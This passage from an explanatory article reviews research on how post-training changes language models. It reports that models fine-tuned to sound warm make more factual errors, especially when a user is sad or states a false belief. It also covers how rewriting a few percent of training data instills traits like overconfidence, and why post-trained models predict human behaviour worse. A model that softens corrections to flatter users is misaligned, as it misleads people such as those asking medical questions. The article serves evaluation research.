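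The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across four sets of questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap between the models was 6.8 points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness, and 12.1 when the user stated a false belief along with some emotion.

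Scores on the standard benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, except that the Llama 8B model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were somewhat shorter, but a difference of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', depending on the condition. The warm rewrites may have softened some corrections as well as the tone, in which case the models learned from changed content too, but the result is the same for a user who asks a medical question while upset.

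These results give evaluators reason not to dismiss a change in tone as harmless, particularly when judges have rewarded friendliness, as users did before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. However, they don't show that preference training causes the same errors. The test is easy to repeat on Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints. The evaluator would ask both the same factual questions, with and without a sentence in which the user expresses sadness or a mistaken belief, and compare the errors. If DPO raises errors only on the questions with the added sentence, the problem won't appear in ordinary accuracy scores.

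Some developers change a model's manner on purpose, which they call character training. Bhalla and colleagues did this with preference training, using reward shaping in the opposite direction to add reward for playfulness during DPO on Dolci. A model judge rated the playfulness of the answers from 0 to 4, with the ordinary DPO model as the zero point. Playfulness rose steadily with the size of the added reward, and benchmark accuracy fell slightly at the highest levels.

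In a separate experiment, they rewrote 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the preference pairs to display a trait, such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence. That was enough for the trained Llama model to show the trait in its answers to ordinary prompts. Because they altered the data for both stages, the experiment doesn't show how much preference training contributed.

A high trait score shows that the model's answers sound playful or cheerful, but it may lose that manner when circumstances change. To find out whether the model has acquired a lasting character, an evaluator would have to test it in long conversations, on unfamiliar subjects, after a user asks it to behave differently, and after further training.

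### Predicting what people do

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting human behaviour, a skill that capability benchmarks don't measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments containing almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to that response.

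Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo 3 families did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The gap has grown in newer releases, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Post-trained models may predict people less well partly because they spread their probabilities less widely, while people are inconsistent. But these models were also worse at picking the single most likely response, so a narrower spread can't be the only cause. The largest differences were in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's biases and shortcuts, which training for correct answers then overwrites. If so, a model could predict people less well because it reasons better. That would be a problem for someone simulating survey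 respondents, who needs the model to reproduce people's mistakes, but not for someone asking for tax advice.

Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better after fine-tuning, even on tasks that weren't in its training data.

These comparisons are between the base model and the finished one, so SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning could have caused the differences. An evaluator could separate their effects using Olmo's released checkpoints. This would only require computing the probability that each checkpoint assigns to the recorded human responses, without generating answers or using a judge.
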